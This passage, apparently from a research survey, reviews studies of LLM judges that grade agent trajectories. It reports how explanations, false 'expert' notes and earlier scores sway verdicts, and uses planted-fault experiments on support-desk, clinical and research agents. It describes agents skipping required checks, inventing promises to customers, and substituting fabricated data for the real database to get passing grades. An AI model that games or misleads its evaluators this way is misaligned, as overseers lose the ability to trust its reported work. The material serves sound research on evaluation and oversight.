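When shown no explanation, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Adding a justification raised that rate by 12.7 points and the acceptance rate for right answers by 10.7 points. In signal detection terms, the criterion $c$ fell by 0.39 with the justification and by 0.45 with the reasoning, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. Average discrimination, $d'$, rose by less than 0.1, and the intervals for that change include zero. The explanations therefore made the judges more lenient on average, but did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

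These explanations did not clearly help the judges tell right answers from wrong ones, so the judges had little basis for accepting more answers, even though a good explanation can reasonably count as some evidence when wrong answers are often harder to defend. The problem barely showed in overall accuracy, which fell from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges' extra acceptances of right answers nearly offset their extra acceptances of wrong ones.

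The effect on a reported success rate is much larger. If a model is right half the time, then at the average rates in the table, the judges would report a success rate of 67% when it gave only its answers and 79% when it added a justification to each. A model that explains its answers could therefore outrank an equally accurate one that doesn't. Recalibrating the judge on bare answers would not solve this, because adding explanations shifts the judge's threshold.

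Cai and colleagues also tested whether any similar-looking text would have the same effect. A generic paragraph about "key visual elements", with nothing specific to the question, made the judges slightly stricter ($c$ rose by 0.08). Reasoning taken from a different question in the same field made all 14 judges stricter, by 0.95 on average. So the effect depends on the explanation's content, which has to support the answer being judged. The judges also made some use of the images, since replacing them with blanks reduced $d'$ in 40 of 44 comparisons.

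The effect varied widely between models. When they saw a justification, the eight open-weight judges accepted wrong answers about 20 percentage points more often, and four of the six proprietary judges did so 4 to 8 points more often. The other two accepted fewer wrong answers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate falling from 38.5% to 32.3% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 71.9% to 61.5%. Luna also accepted more right answers, so it seems to have made good use of the justifications, although it became more lenient on a second dataset. The proprietary judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting their providers offered, which may have made them easier to sway. In a separate test, however, the effect persisted when judges had to reason before giving a verdict.

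Two further results are relevant to trajectories, which mix explanation with work. Merging the answer and its explanation into one response increased the explanation's effect on ratings of wrong answers from about 0.14 of the full scale to between 0.20 and 0.23. On a separate set of questions about objects in pictures, judges accepted 27.0% of wrong answers shown alone, 42.5% with a justification, and 49.7% when a red box also marked the object that the answer named. The box was accurate even when the answer was wrong. An agent's record may likewise contain accurate details that have no bearing on whether the work is sound. In the kettle refund example, the price and delivery date are correct, but neither shows that the agent ran the eligibility check.

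Cai and colleagues tested remedies only against explanations written to persuade, which had about the same average effect as ordinary ones. The best remedy was a one-line instruction to be conservative about accepting the answer. It raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0, so developers would need to test it on their own judge.

A January 2026 study of judges that evaluate whole web-agent trajectories found that changing only the wording of the agent's stated reasoning, and not its actions or observations, made judges wrongly accept more trajectories. The remedies it tried only partly reduced this effect.

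### Opinions given to judges that can check the work

If a judge gives too much weight to what it reads, an obvious response is to let it inspect the result itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Each judge had the agent's full trajectory and tools suited to the task, for running code, querying a database, inspecting files or searching the web. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from five datasets: three parts of AJ-Bench (databases, file systems and web research), SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work). The datasets' own checking programs determined whether each agent had succeeded.

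Each judge first assessed every trajectory three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the procedure with one sentence added to the judge's instructions, stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory. The sentence always contradicted the judge's first verdict. If the judge had passed the trajectory, the expert was confident that some requirements were unmet, and if the judge had failed it, the expert was confident that all were met. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. Taking majorities reduces chance changes but cannot eliminate them.

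The false note led every judge to reverse correct verdicts on every dataset, up to 40% of them. Open-weight and proprietary judges were about equally susceptible. Even a much weaker note, from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run, led judges to reverse about one in ten correct verdicts.

One task was to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge counted the new rows, checked their contents and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With a note that the agent had definitely failed, the same judge ran much the same checks and again found all 200 rows. It acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the run with a confidence of 0.70. The change is larger than a drop from 0.99 to 0.70 suggests, because the two scores are for opposite verdicts.

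A person in the judge's position might also hesitate, since an expert could know of a requirement that isn't in the record. But here the judge had checked the stated requirements directly and could not name one the agent had missed.

False notes can also lead a judge to accept bad work. In another task, an agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it created its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that all the requirements were met, it made 11 calls, never queried the real tables and rated the work 95% complete. It flagged that the agent seemed to have created the data, but only as a minor concern.

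These judges could also be pushed toward rejecting sound work. Their errors followed the direction of the note, and on four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned somewhat more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where Brown and colleagues suspect that the judges may have seen the tasks in training, or that passing tests in the record made a false claim of failure harder to accept.

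#### Why checking did not prevent the errors

The two Claude judges tended to change correct verdicts more often when they took more turns, with correlations of 0.23 for Sonnet and 0.21 for Opus. The open-weight judges tended to do so less often, with correlations of −0.27 for GPT-OSS-120B and −0.12 for Qwen3-235B. All four correlations are weak, and none shows that investigation causes or prevents the errors. Difficult runs probably take longer to check and leave more room for doubt. A judge may also keep looking because its findings conflict with the note, as in the migration example, where it recounted the rows to try to reconcile them with the expert's claim. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling these judges to look harder would not solve the problem, but establishing that would require varying the amount of investigation directly.

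There is better evidence that the Claude judges often had the right answer and abandoned it. Three language models compared both versions of each judge's run, along with the correct verdict, and explained why the judge had changed its mind. In 75% of Opus's errors and 67% of Sonnet's, they concluded that the judge had investigated about as thoroughly as before, reached the same conclusion and then reversed it to agree with the note. They attributed the other errors to the judge inventing evidence or a requirement, or ending its investigation too soon. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed it on the theory that the official checker would look in a different directory. The open-weight judges' errors were spread more evenly across the three types. Because these percentages come from LLM judges, one of which was Opus 4.7, they are less reliable than the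 rates of overturned verdicts.

Access to tools can still help when nobody gives the judge a false opinion. *Verifying the Verifiers* tests AutoTriage, a system that decides whether a failed run was the agent's fault or the result of a defect in the task. It compares three models, each with text only, with read-only access and with a full sandbox, an isolated environment where the judge can execute code. The best of the nine combinations used the full sandbox. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was about $\kappa = 0.83$, compared with 0.929 between the human annotators. The two studies are compatible, because a judge may need tools to find the relevant evidence and still defer to someone who contradicts it.

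#### What makes a note persuasive

Brown and colleagues varied the note in a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which the judge marked which of seven or nine listed kinds of error appeared in a failed trajectory. A note asserting that the errors were present made the judge mark many more of them than a note asking it to check for them. Confident notes had more effect than tentative ones, and notes attributed to a domain expert had more effect than notes attributed to another LLM judge. Naming a reviewer without reporting an opinion had about the same effect as an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A note in the judge's instructions, or in a message at the end, had roughly twice the effect of one inserted into the trajectory.

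Developers often supply this kind of context for good reasons, for example when a cheaper model screens runs before a stronger one judges them. The results suggest that developers should ask the stronger model to check a specific concern instead of passing on the cheaper model's conclusion.

The false notes resemble a test for outcome bias, the tendency to judge the steps of a run by its result. A proper test would keep the steps fixed, change only the result and ask the judge to rate the steps. In most of this study, the judge had to decide whether the agent had succeeded, and the note made a claim about that same question. A text-editing task came a little closer to a proper test. There, a note claiming failure led the judge to lower its completeness score from 100% to 88% because two of the agent's editing macros were not "meaningful", which the task had never required.

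#### How well the remedies worked

The researchers tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and pooled the results from all five datasets. The first was a warning not to defer to any prior review or stated outcome. The second was a checklist that required the judge to cite specific evidence for each requirement. The third was a longer set of instructions based on lessons from the judge's earlier runs. In the fourth, a second reviewer without tools audited each failing verdict and overturned any that did not cite a specific failure.

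| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to defer | 5% | 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% |
| Instructions from earlier runs | 8% | 13% |
| Audit of failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The last column is included because the note always contradicted the judge, so it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. Sonnet followed 30% of true notes and 18% of false ones, which suggests that it was not deferring blindly. Brown and colleagues found that about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. In the rest, the judge reached the right verdict without really improving its work.

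The warning was the most effective remedy against false notes, but it also made the judge ignore more of the true ones. If every note contradicts the judge's unaided verdict, the figures in the table imply that the warning improves overall accuracy when those verdicts are right more than about 58% of the time and reduces it when they are right less often. The researchers caution that they wrote the warning and the longer instructions knowing what the false note would look like, so both may do worse against an unexpected one.

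### Earlier scores

A judge can also see an opinion as a number. Many systems send work back for revision until a judge approves it, and the earlier score may stay in the prompt when the judge sees the work again. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the earlier score affects the next one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in people, whose estimates drift toward a number they have just seen even if it is uninformative.

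The researchers used 20 fixed texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In the main comparison, a judge saw either the text alone or the text with a note that labelled it a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4. The texts never changed, so the note was irrelevant to their quality, but the judges did not know that the score was random.

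| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Scores fell by more than the statistical uncertainty for seven of the eight judges, all except Llama-3.1-8B, although two of those falls were tiny. The increases in acceptance in the last two rows are also within the margin of uncertainty. Code review was the least affected category: its scores fell by an average of 0.05, compared with about 0.3 in each of the others. These results come from only 20 texts, however many times each judge scored them, and newer judges may react differently.

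A low earlier score therefore made most of these judges stricter. The study does not establish that a high score would make them more lenient, because every earlier score was below the threshold. It also does not separate the effect of the number from that of the rest of the note. In the few cases examined more closely, most clearly with GPT-4.1, adding the note changed the scores a great deal, but changing the number in it made comparatively little difference. This differs somewhat from classic anchoring, in which a higher number leads to a higher estimate. The judges may have read any score below 4 as a sign that an earlier judge had rejected the work. If so, the result is close to what Brown and colleagues found with written opinions.

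Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect on categorical decisions. On human-labelled industry data, a wrong earlier label changed 10.18% of correct judgments to match it and prevented 48% of the corrections that judges would otherwise have made. On the numerical task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the overall effect, but the warning improved accuracy on the industry data.

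When a judge assesses work step by step, this is a reason to hide its earlier verdicts from it, as *Counsel* does. Otherwise, a judge that has just marked one step as wrong may mark down the next step even if it is sound. For the same reason, developers should remove old scores before asking a judge to assess revised work, unless they want to check whether particular faults have been fixed.

### Order and length in trajectories

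*BabelJudge* includes a method for measuring position and length biases directly on trajectories. The judge compares a trajectory that should be correct with an altered copy, in both orders, and chooses the better one each time. The nine kinds of alteration are illustrated here with the kettle refund.

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Change the value of an argument | Refund 45 euros instead of 40 |
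| Swap in the wrong tool | Fetch the policy where the agent should look up the order |
| Insert a call to an invented tool | Call a "loyalty scanner" that does not exist |
| Remove a required argument | Issue a refund without an amount |
| Add a meaningless argument | Include a colour in the refund request |
| Drop an intermediate step | Leave out the policy lookup |
| Change a tool's result | Have the order lookup return the wrong price |
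| Stop halfway | End the run before the refund |
| Repeat steps | Look up the same order three times |

The first eight alterations test whether the judge notices a defect. The ninth tests for length bias by making the trajectory longer without adding anything useful. Trajectory-length bias is the share of these pairs in which the judge prefers the longer trajectory. Presenting each pair in both orders also measures position bias. The judge can read either the tool calls alone or the full record with the agent's thoughts, so an experimenter could use the same pairs to test whether the thoughts affect its choices.

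*BabelJudge* reports no results for trajectories. Its only experiment tests one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on single answers in four languages. The judge chose the padded answer in 7.5% of the English comparisons and 25% of the Hindi ones, with only 40 comparisons per language. The length test lengthens only the worse item, the same limitation that Lukassen and colleagues identified in CALM. A fuller test would also include pairs in which the better trajectory is longer, for example because the agent took an extra step to run the eligibility check.

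*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is a benchmark for judges and reward models (models trained to score work) that evaluate trajectories. In tasks where no tool was relevant, judges often penalised a direct answer and preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls. They also tended to reward an agent for retrying after an error, even if it repeated exactly the call that had just failed. Both patterns suggest that judges may give credit for visible effort. But this evidence is weaker than a comparison that adds steps to the same run, because it comes from an analysis of errors on different trajectories, which could differ in other ways.

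The same benchmark shows that length can make a judge less accurate without making it prefer longer runs. Performance declined as trajectories grew, most steeply for language models making pairwise choices, perhaps because they must read two full trajectories at once. Reward models that scored one trajectory at a time declined more gradually. The two groups differ in both the type of model and the form of the judgment, so we can't tell which explains the steeper decline. But judges did best on trajectories of medium length and also found short ones hard, so the difficulty of the tasks probably explains part of the pattern.

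## Experiments that plant a fault in a sound trajectory

The experiments with notes, scores and explanations changed what accompanied the work, while another group of studies changes the work itself. The experimenter takes a sound trajectory, changes one step and checks whether the judge rejects the result. Software engineers have tested their own tests this way since the 1970s, by putting known bugs into working programs and counting how many the tests catch. The method gives exact labels without human annotators, and the original trajectory serves as a control for each faulty one. Mohammadi, whose support desk was the model for the kettle refund example, shows how misleading the results can be without that control.

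### The simulated support desk

The desk has seven tools, which fetch a customer, an order or a policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and send a reply. A written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. The agent must then refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate, and its reply may state only what the observations support. Two of the six scenarios end in a refund, either in full or minus a restocking fee. The other four end in escalation because the return window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else or the shop has already refunded it.

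The agent in these runs is a fixed script, not a language model. The script carries out the procedure in six steps, and an automated test confirms for every case that it breaks no rule and reaches the required result. To plant one of six types of fault, a program edits the script's list of calls at one step and replays the list in a fresh copy of the environment, so nobody writes an observation by hand.

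| Fault | Example | Required result survives | Reply changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Always | No |
| Invented argument | Fetches the policy for a product that does not exist | Always | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order without checking eligibility | Only at full price | No |
| Ignored observation | Refunds 40 euros when the check authorised 36 | Never | No |
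| Early stop | Stops before any refund or escalation and promises to get back to the customer | Never | Yes |
| Invented promise | Tells the customer that a courier will collect the item | Always | Yes |

The 400 trajectories consist of 100 clean runs and 50 faulty runs of each type. Of the 300 faults, 175 are silent, meaning that the run still produces the required result, and 125 are loud.

### Paired discrimination

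One of the judges, Qwen2.5-14B, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It rejected 34% of the runs with a wrong tool, 34% of those with an invented argument, 74% of those with a skipped check and 76% of those with an ignored observation. It could not have detected any of these faults, because in all four types the reply is identical, character for character, to the reply in the clean parent. The two higher rates therefore do not show that the judge catches about three quarters of improper refunds.

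Mohammadi's measure exposes the problem by subtracting the judge's rejections of the clean parents:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty trajectories rejected} - \text{share of their clean parents rejected}.$$

This quantity, called paired discrimination, is zero for any judge that treats the two groups alike, such as one that accepts everything or rejects everything. In the notation used earlier, it equals $(1-F)-(1-H)$, or $H-F$, measured on matched pairs. The reply-only judge graded 151 pairs in which the reply was unchanged and gave both members of each pair the same verdict, so its paired discrimination was zero.

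The apparent detection rates came from the judge's attitude to different kinds of case.

| Scenario | Clean runs rejected | Faulty runs with an unchanged reply rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full-price refund | 13 of 17 | 34 of 43 |
| Refund less a restocking fee | 10 of 17 | 67 of 93 |
| Already refunded, escalated | 10 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Other escalations | 0 of 50 | 0 of 48 |

The judge treated most replies that announced a refund as suspect, although its prompt included a warning that unseen steps are not evidence of a failure. Skipped checks and ignored observations can occur only where a refund is due, so those two types scored high. The other two types occur in every scenario and scored lower. When Mohammadi reran the same model and prompt two months later on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the four rates fell to between 20% and 26%. One fell by more than 50 points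 even though the judge's input was the same, and paired discrimination was still zero.

Sorting the faults into silent and loud does not solve this. The reply-only judge rejected 84% of loud faults, the errors that matter most, and 45% of silent ones, but the paired figures are only +0.393 and +0.048. All of that discrimination comes from the two fault types that change the reply: early stops, which are always loud, and invented promises, which are always silent. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the judge responded to the broken result or just found early stops easier to spot than invented promises.

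*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) repeated the design with agents that work in electronic health records. Ghafouri planted 416 faults in 193 clean runs, including tenfold dosing errors, orders for the wrong patient and skipped laboratory checks. Of the clean runs, 137 are real runs by language-model agents that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter programmed check. Six open-weight models served as judges. When they saw only the task and the final answer, their paired discrimination was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged, and they rejected 56% of the clean runs. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request, to check that judges were responding to the faults rather than to signs of editing. These edits made little difference.

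### How the judges compared

Mohammadi tested four arrangements of language models, as well as a program that applies eight fixed rules. The step-checking judges read the whole trajectory and had to assess each step against the procedure before giving one verdict on the run. The last column is calculated for a service in which 5% of runs are faulty.

| Judge | Faulty runs rejected | Clean runs rejected | Paired discrimination | Share of rejections that are correct |
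|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only, 14B | 61.3% | 33.0% | +0.163 | 9% |
| Step-checking, 14B | 85.7% | 0% | +0.829 | 100% |
| Step-checking, 8B | 99.0% | 100% | −0.012 | 5% |
| Step-checking, 14B, vote of three samples | 84.3% | 1.0% | +0.813 | 82% |
| Eight programmed rules | 66.7% | 0% | +0.602 | 100% |

For the reply-only judge, subtracting the second column from the first gives 0.28, well above the paired figure of 0.163. The planted faults are concentrated in the refund scenarios, where this judge rejects many clean runs too, and a simple subtraction credits it with some of those rejections. Pairing compares each fault with a clean run of the same case. (It also leaves out 49 faults whose parents the judges did not grade in the main experiment.)

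Llama 3.1 8B would rank first by faults caught, but it rejected 397 of the 400 trajectories, which makes its verdicts as useless as those of a judge that accepts nearly everything. Its explanations were short, and the 400 verdicts contained only 15 distinct texts. Yet it named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it rejected, whereas always naming the same step would have been right about a third of the time. It seems to have detected where the faults were without this affecting its verdicts. A different prompt might have made better use of the model. Its small size alone doesn't explain the result, because in Ghafouri's study Qwen3 8B rejected 87% of faulty runs and only 13% of clean ones.

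Taking a majority of three samples from the 14B judge tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain, since the samples mostly missed the same faults. The programmed rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, because no rule required the agent to read the policy or checked the text of the reply. Mohammadi later added a ninth rule that required the script's exact order of calls. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults without rejecting a clean run, but it rejected 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other eight rules had passed. In some of those 27 runs the agent had merely escalated twice, while in 17 it had escalated without checking eligibility.

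Rules and judges can complement each other. Ghafouri's programmed checker caught 71% of the medical faults, a majority of the six judges caught 87%, and the two methods together caught 97%. The benchmark's original grader scored 91% overall but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

### What the judge reads and what it is asked

Mohammadi ran the 14B model as a judge in all four combinations of input and task to separate their effects, and published predictions before the runs.

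| Judge reads | Judge's task | Clean runs rejected | $\Delta$, reply unchanged | $\Delta$, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

No instruction could make up for leaving the steps out of what the judge read. Once the judge could read them, it caught most of the faults, even when the prompt told it to reject a run only if the reply gave a reason to. It caught all 100 refunds made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. Telling it to check each step closed that gap, so the instruction mattered mainly for faults that did not affect the money.

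A flaw in the planted faults could have helped the judge here. Planting a fault leaves the script's reply unchanged, so in 75 of the loud runs the reply gives the authorised amount even though the agent refunded the full price. A real agent would probably have given the amount it refunded. But the judge asked only about the reply also caught all 25 skipped checks at full price, where the two amounts match, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

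Ghafouri divided the evidence more finely. These are averages for the six judges, all with the instruction to examine each step.

| Judge reads | Clean runs rejected | $\Delta$, answer unchanged | $\Delta$, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the tool calls | 39% | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Also the record system's responses | 7% | +0.81 | +0.68 |
| Also the agent's stated reasoning | 6% | +0.81 | +0.59 |

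When judges saw only the tool calls, they rejected well over a third of sound work, perhaps because they could not confirm that an order was justified. Showing them the system's responses reduced false rejections by far the most. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered discrimination by 0.18 on runs that misreported a clinical value. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that a plausible explanation makes judges more willing to accept a wrong answer, though Ghafouri did not test explanations separately from the rest of the run.

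Instructions mattered less in the medical study. With the evidence held constant, asking the judge for an overall assessment, a step-by-step examination or a clinical safety checklist changed paired discrimination by at most 0.10. The two studies probably differ because all three of Ghafouri's instructions concerned the whole task, whereas one of Mohammadi's directed the judge to the reply. The medical study also gives slight evidence against the idea that asking for an overall impression hides local faults. On faults that left the answer unchanged, judges with the full trajectory scored +0.80 when asked for an overall assessment and +0.81 when told to examine each step.

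Developers can also deprive a judge of evidence by accident. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found that the software preparing trajectories for their judges had dropped every structured tool call, leaving 53 of the 60 evaluated steps blank. When the record stopped at a blank step, the judge built on Claude Opus 5 abstained at least once on every one. The other four judges sometimes abstained too, but they also rejected blank steps. GPT-5.6 Terra consistently rejected 20 of the 26 blank steps that the benchmark labelled as errors and 13 of the 27 that it labelled correct, while GPT-5.6 Luna consistently rejected 20 of the errors and 22 of the correct steps. These were labelled steps from recorded runs rather than planted faults, but the comparison works in the same way. Luna clearly wasn't detecting the errors, because it rejected correct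 steps at a similar rate. After the researchers restored the calls, the Opus 5 judge's rejections rose from 2 to 20 of the 30 faulty steps and from 0 to 2 of the 30 correct ones.

### Faults that judges read and still accept

The 14B step-checking judge caught every silent fault that left the reply unchanged, but it was poor at catching invented promises. In one run, the reply ends "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", but no observation mentions a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and accepted the run with a confidence of 0.92.

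The judge's paired discrimination on this type was only +0.18, about the same as the +0.16 of the judge that never saw the steps. Even that overstates its ability, because the planted promises use only four sentences, and the judge caught the one offering a ten-euro voucher in 8 of 8 attempts but the other three in only 1 of 42. A keyword search of its explanations suggests that it usually considered the reply, since the explanations for 39 of its 41 misses discuss the reply and at least 11 name the invented content. The procedure in the prompt explicitly said that the reply must assert only what the observations support.

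Medical judges had similar trouble with false statements about the record. When a run cited a value that contradicted the system's response, the six judges rejected it 49% of the time on average, and their paired discrimination was 0.45, the lowest for any fault type. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations given for mistaken acceptances and found nine in which the judge acknowledged the contradiction but still called the run safe. Those nine cases look more like leniency than a failure to notice. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) likewise describes LLM judges failing to recognise false claims of success by customer-service agents.

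The judges missed fewer omissions than the tests on single answers might suggest. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught every skipped eligibility check without rejecting any of the original sound trajectories. Ghafouri's judges rejected 95% of the runs with a skipped laboratory check. But their paired discrimination on missing steps was at most 0.74, which implies that they also rejected at least a fifth of the matching clean runs.

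Judges of clinical notes do much worse. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from notes of medical consultations and gave judges both the note and the transcript. The judges scored the damaged note below the intact one in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 79% to 94% when the note contained an added or altered fact. (Fox and colleagues also call this measure paired discrimination, but chance is 0.5 on their scale and zero on Mohammadi's.) Judges probably do better with a written procedure because it names the steps that must be present, whereas a judge of notes is only asked whether anything is missing. Consistent with this, detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Judging an agent whose task has no written procedure may be more like judging clinical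 notes.

### When faults are rare

Three quarters of Mohammadi's trajectories are faulty, but the operators of a working service would hope for far fewer. Suppose 500 of an agent's 10,000 runs are faulty. The reply-only judge would reject 61.3% of the faulty runs, or about 307, and 33% of the 9,500 sound ones, or 3,135. Only 9% of its rejections would be correct, and staff reviewing them would spend most of their time on sound runs.

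The step-checking judge rejected no clean runs, so at the observed rates all its rejections are correct. But it graded only 100 clean runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its false rejection rate extends to 3.6%. At that rate it would reject about 340 sound runs along with 430 faulty ones, and only 55% of its rejections would be correct. It would have to grade about 740 clean runs without rejecting any to bring the upper limit down to 0.5%. At that limit, about 90% of its rejections would be correct. In the medical study, which had more clean runs and some false rejections, 63% of the strongest judge's rejections would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, and 25% if 1% were.

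### From planted faults to real ones

Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5-14B act as the agent in 60 cases. The eight rules and a check of the final result found 13 faulty runs, 10 of them loud. The agent stopped early in all 13, mostly in cases it should have escalated. Two versions of the judge then graded the runs.

| Judge | Runs that failed the checks, rejected | Runs that passed the checks, rejected |
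|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 11 of 13 | 18 of 47 |
| Step-checking | 6 of 13 | 4 of 47 |

Subtracting one rate from the other gives 0.46 for the reply-only judge and 0.38 for the step-checking judge, so checking steps no longer has its large advantage. The step-checking judge accepted seven runs in which the agent looked up the order, stopped and sent a reply that read like a resolution. The same judge had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops, which all end with the same holding message and are much easier to recognise. The trial is small, one model both acted and judged, and the checks could not detect wrong tools or invented promises, so some of the apparent false rejections may be justified. Even so, the trial is a strong reason not to expect a paired discrimination of +0.83 outside the benchmark.

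The overall scores also depend on the share of faults that are invisible in the reply, which the author set at two thirds. Estimates of how common such faults are vary widely. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that 27% to 78% of the successes on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contain a hidden procedural violation. That count includes a broad range of faults, such as misstatements to the customer, and a GPT-5 judge labelled them, so any false rejections by the judge inflate the figure. Ghafouri's programmed rules, which cover fewer kinds of fault, found a problem in only 9 of 587 runs that the medical benchmark had passed.

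Mohammadi's two models were small, but this limit matters less now that other studies have tested larger ones. Ghafouri's judges had up to 120 billion parameters, and their paired discrimination with the full trajectory ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. In the two model families that allowed a comparison, the larger model did better. Medical training did not help. MedGemma 27B scored below the general model of the same size and accepted four of nine tenfold overdoses, which no other judge missed.

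Proprietary models also accept some planted faults. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) made simulated agents break specific guidelines in 318 customer-service dialogues and asked judges for a verdict on every turn. GPT-5 accepted 16% to 22% of the violating turns, depending on the industry, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted 5% to 9%. The researchers conclude that judges are too lenient with violations and too strict with compliant turns. The evidence of strictness is weaker than it looks, because a verdict on a compliant turn counted as correct only if the judge also named the right guideline, and most of GPT-5's errors on those turns involved the wrong guideline. The acceptance rates are probably also too high, because the researchers selected guideline changes whose violations another LLM judge had failed to detect.

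## Judging a whole trajectory against judging each step

Mohammadi's and Ghafouri's judges gave one verdict on each run, even when their instructions told them to examine every step, so those experiments could not show whether a judge does better when it gives a separate verdict on each step. *Time to REFLECT* compares the two formats directly, using research agents, which search for sources on an open question and write a long report with citations. No program can check such a report against a single correct answer, so developers rely heavily on LLM judges to evaluate these agents.

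### Small edits to research runs

The researchers started with trajectories and reports from existing research agents. A language model inserted one fault into each, at a chosen step or passage, and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing confirmed that the edited version contained the fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault ($\kappa = 0.86$). The originals may contain other faults, but these appear in both versions, so they should not favour either.

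| Part edited | Cases | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | Repeated search (29), shallow reflection (40), omitted evidence (36), invented evidence (35) |
| Tool use | 132 | Wrong tool (11), dropped constraint (11), wrong argument (28), irrelevant result (28), wrong source for a claim (28), claim without a source (26) |
| Final report | 200 | Wrong citation (26), missing evidence (28), false claim (29), incomplete coverage (28), drift from the topic (30), poor expression (30), incoherence (29) |

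In one case, an agent is looking for the latest results in the search for dark matter and already has those from one experiment, XENONnT. In the original run it next searches for another experiment, PandaX-4T, but in the edited run it searches for XENONnT again. Some edits to reports are much smaller. One swaps two citation numbers, another changes "selenate" to "selenite", and a third changes "admits" to "admit".

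### Ties count as failures

In the main experiment, 14 judges scored the original and the edited version separately. Each judge read the whole trajectory or report and rated it on several qualities, and the score was the average of these ratings. The judges rated trajectories from 1 to 5 on coherence, agreement with the evidence, information density and quality of synthesis. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original strictly higher than the edited version. These are the results for seven of the judges.

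| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 9.5% |

The highest figure in each column is also the best among all 14 judges. No judge was best at everything. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to the top on tool use but detected fewer than a fifth of the reasoning faults. Results also varied within a single column, where GPT-5.4 detected 10 of the 11 wrong tools but only 20 of the 54 claims with a wrong source or no source.

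The best figures are close to 50%, but that is not the chance level here, because each pair has three possible outcomes: the original scores higher, the two versions tie, or the edited version scores higher. A judge that gave every trajectory a 4 would succeed 0% of the time. If a judge drew its four marks for each trajectory at random, the two averages would tie just under 10% of the time and the judge would succeed about 45% of the time, which is almost exactly the best result on reasoning. The best judges were surely not guessing, but a judge can do better on this measure by varying its scores as well as by detecting faults.

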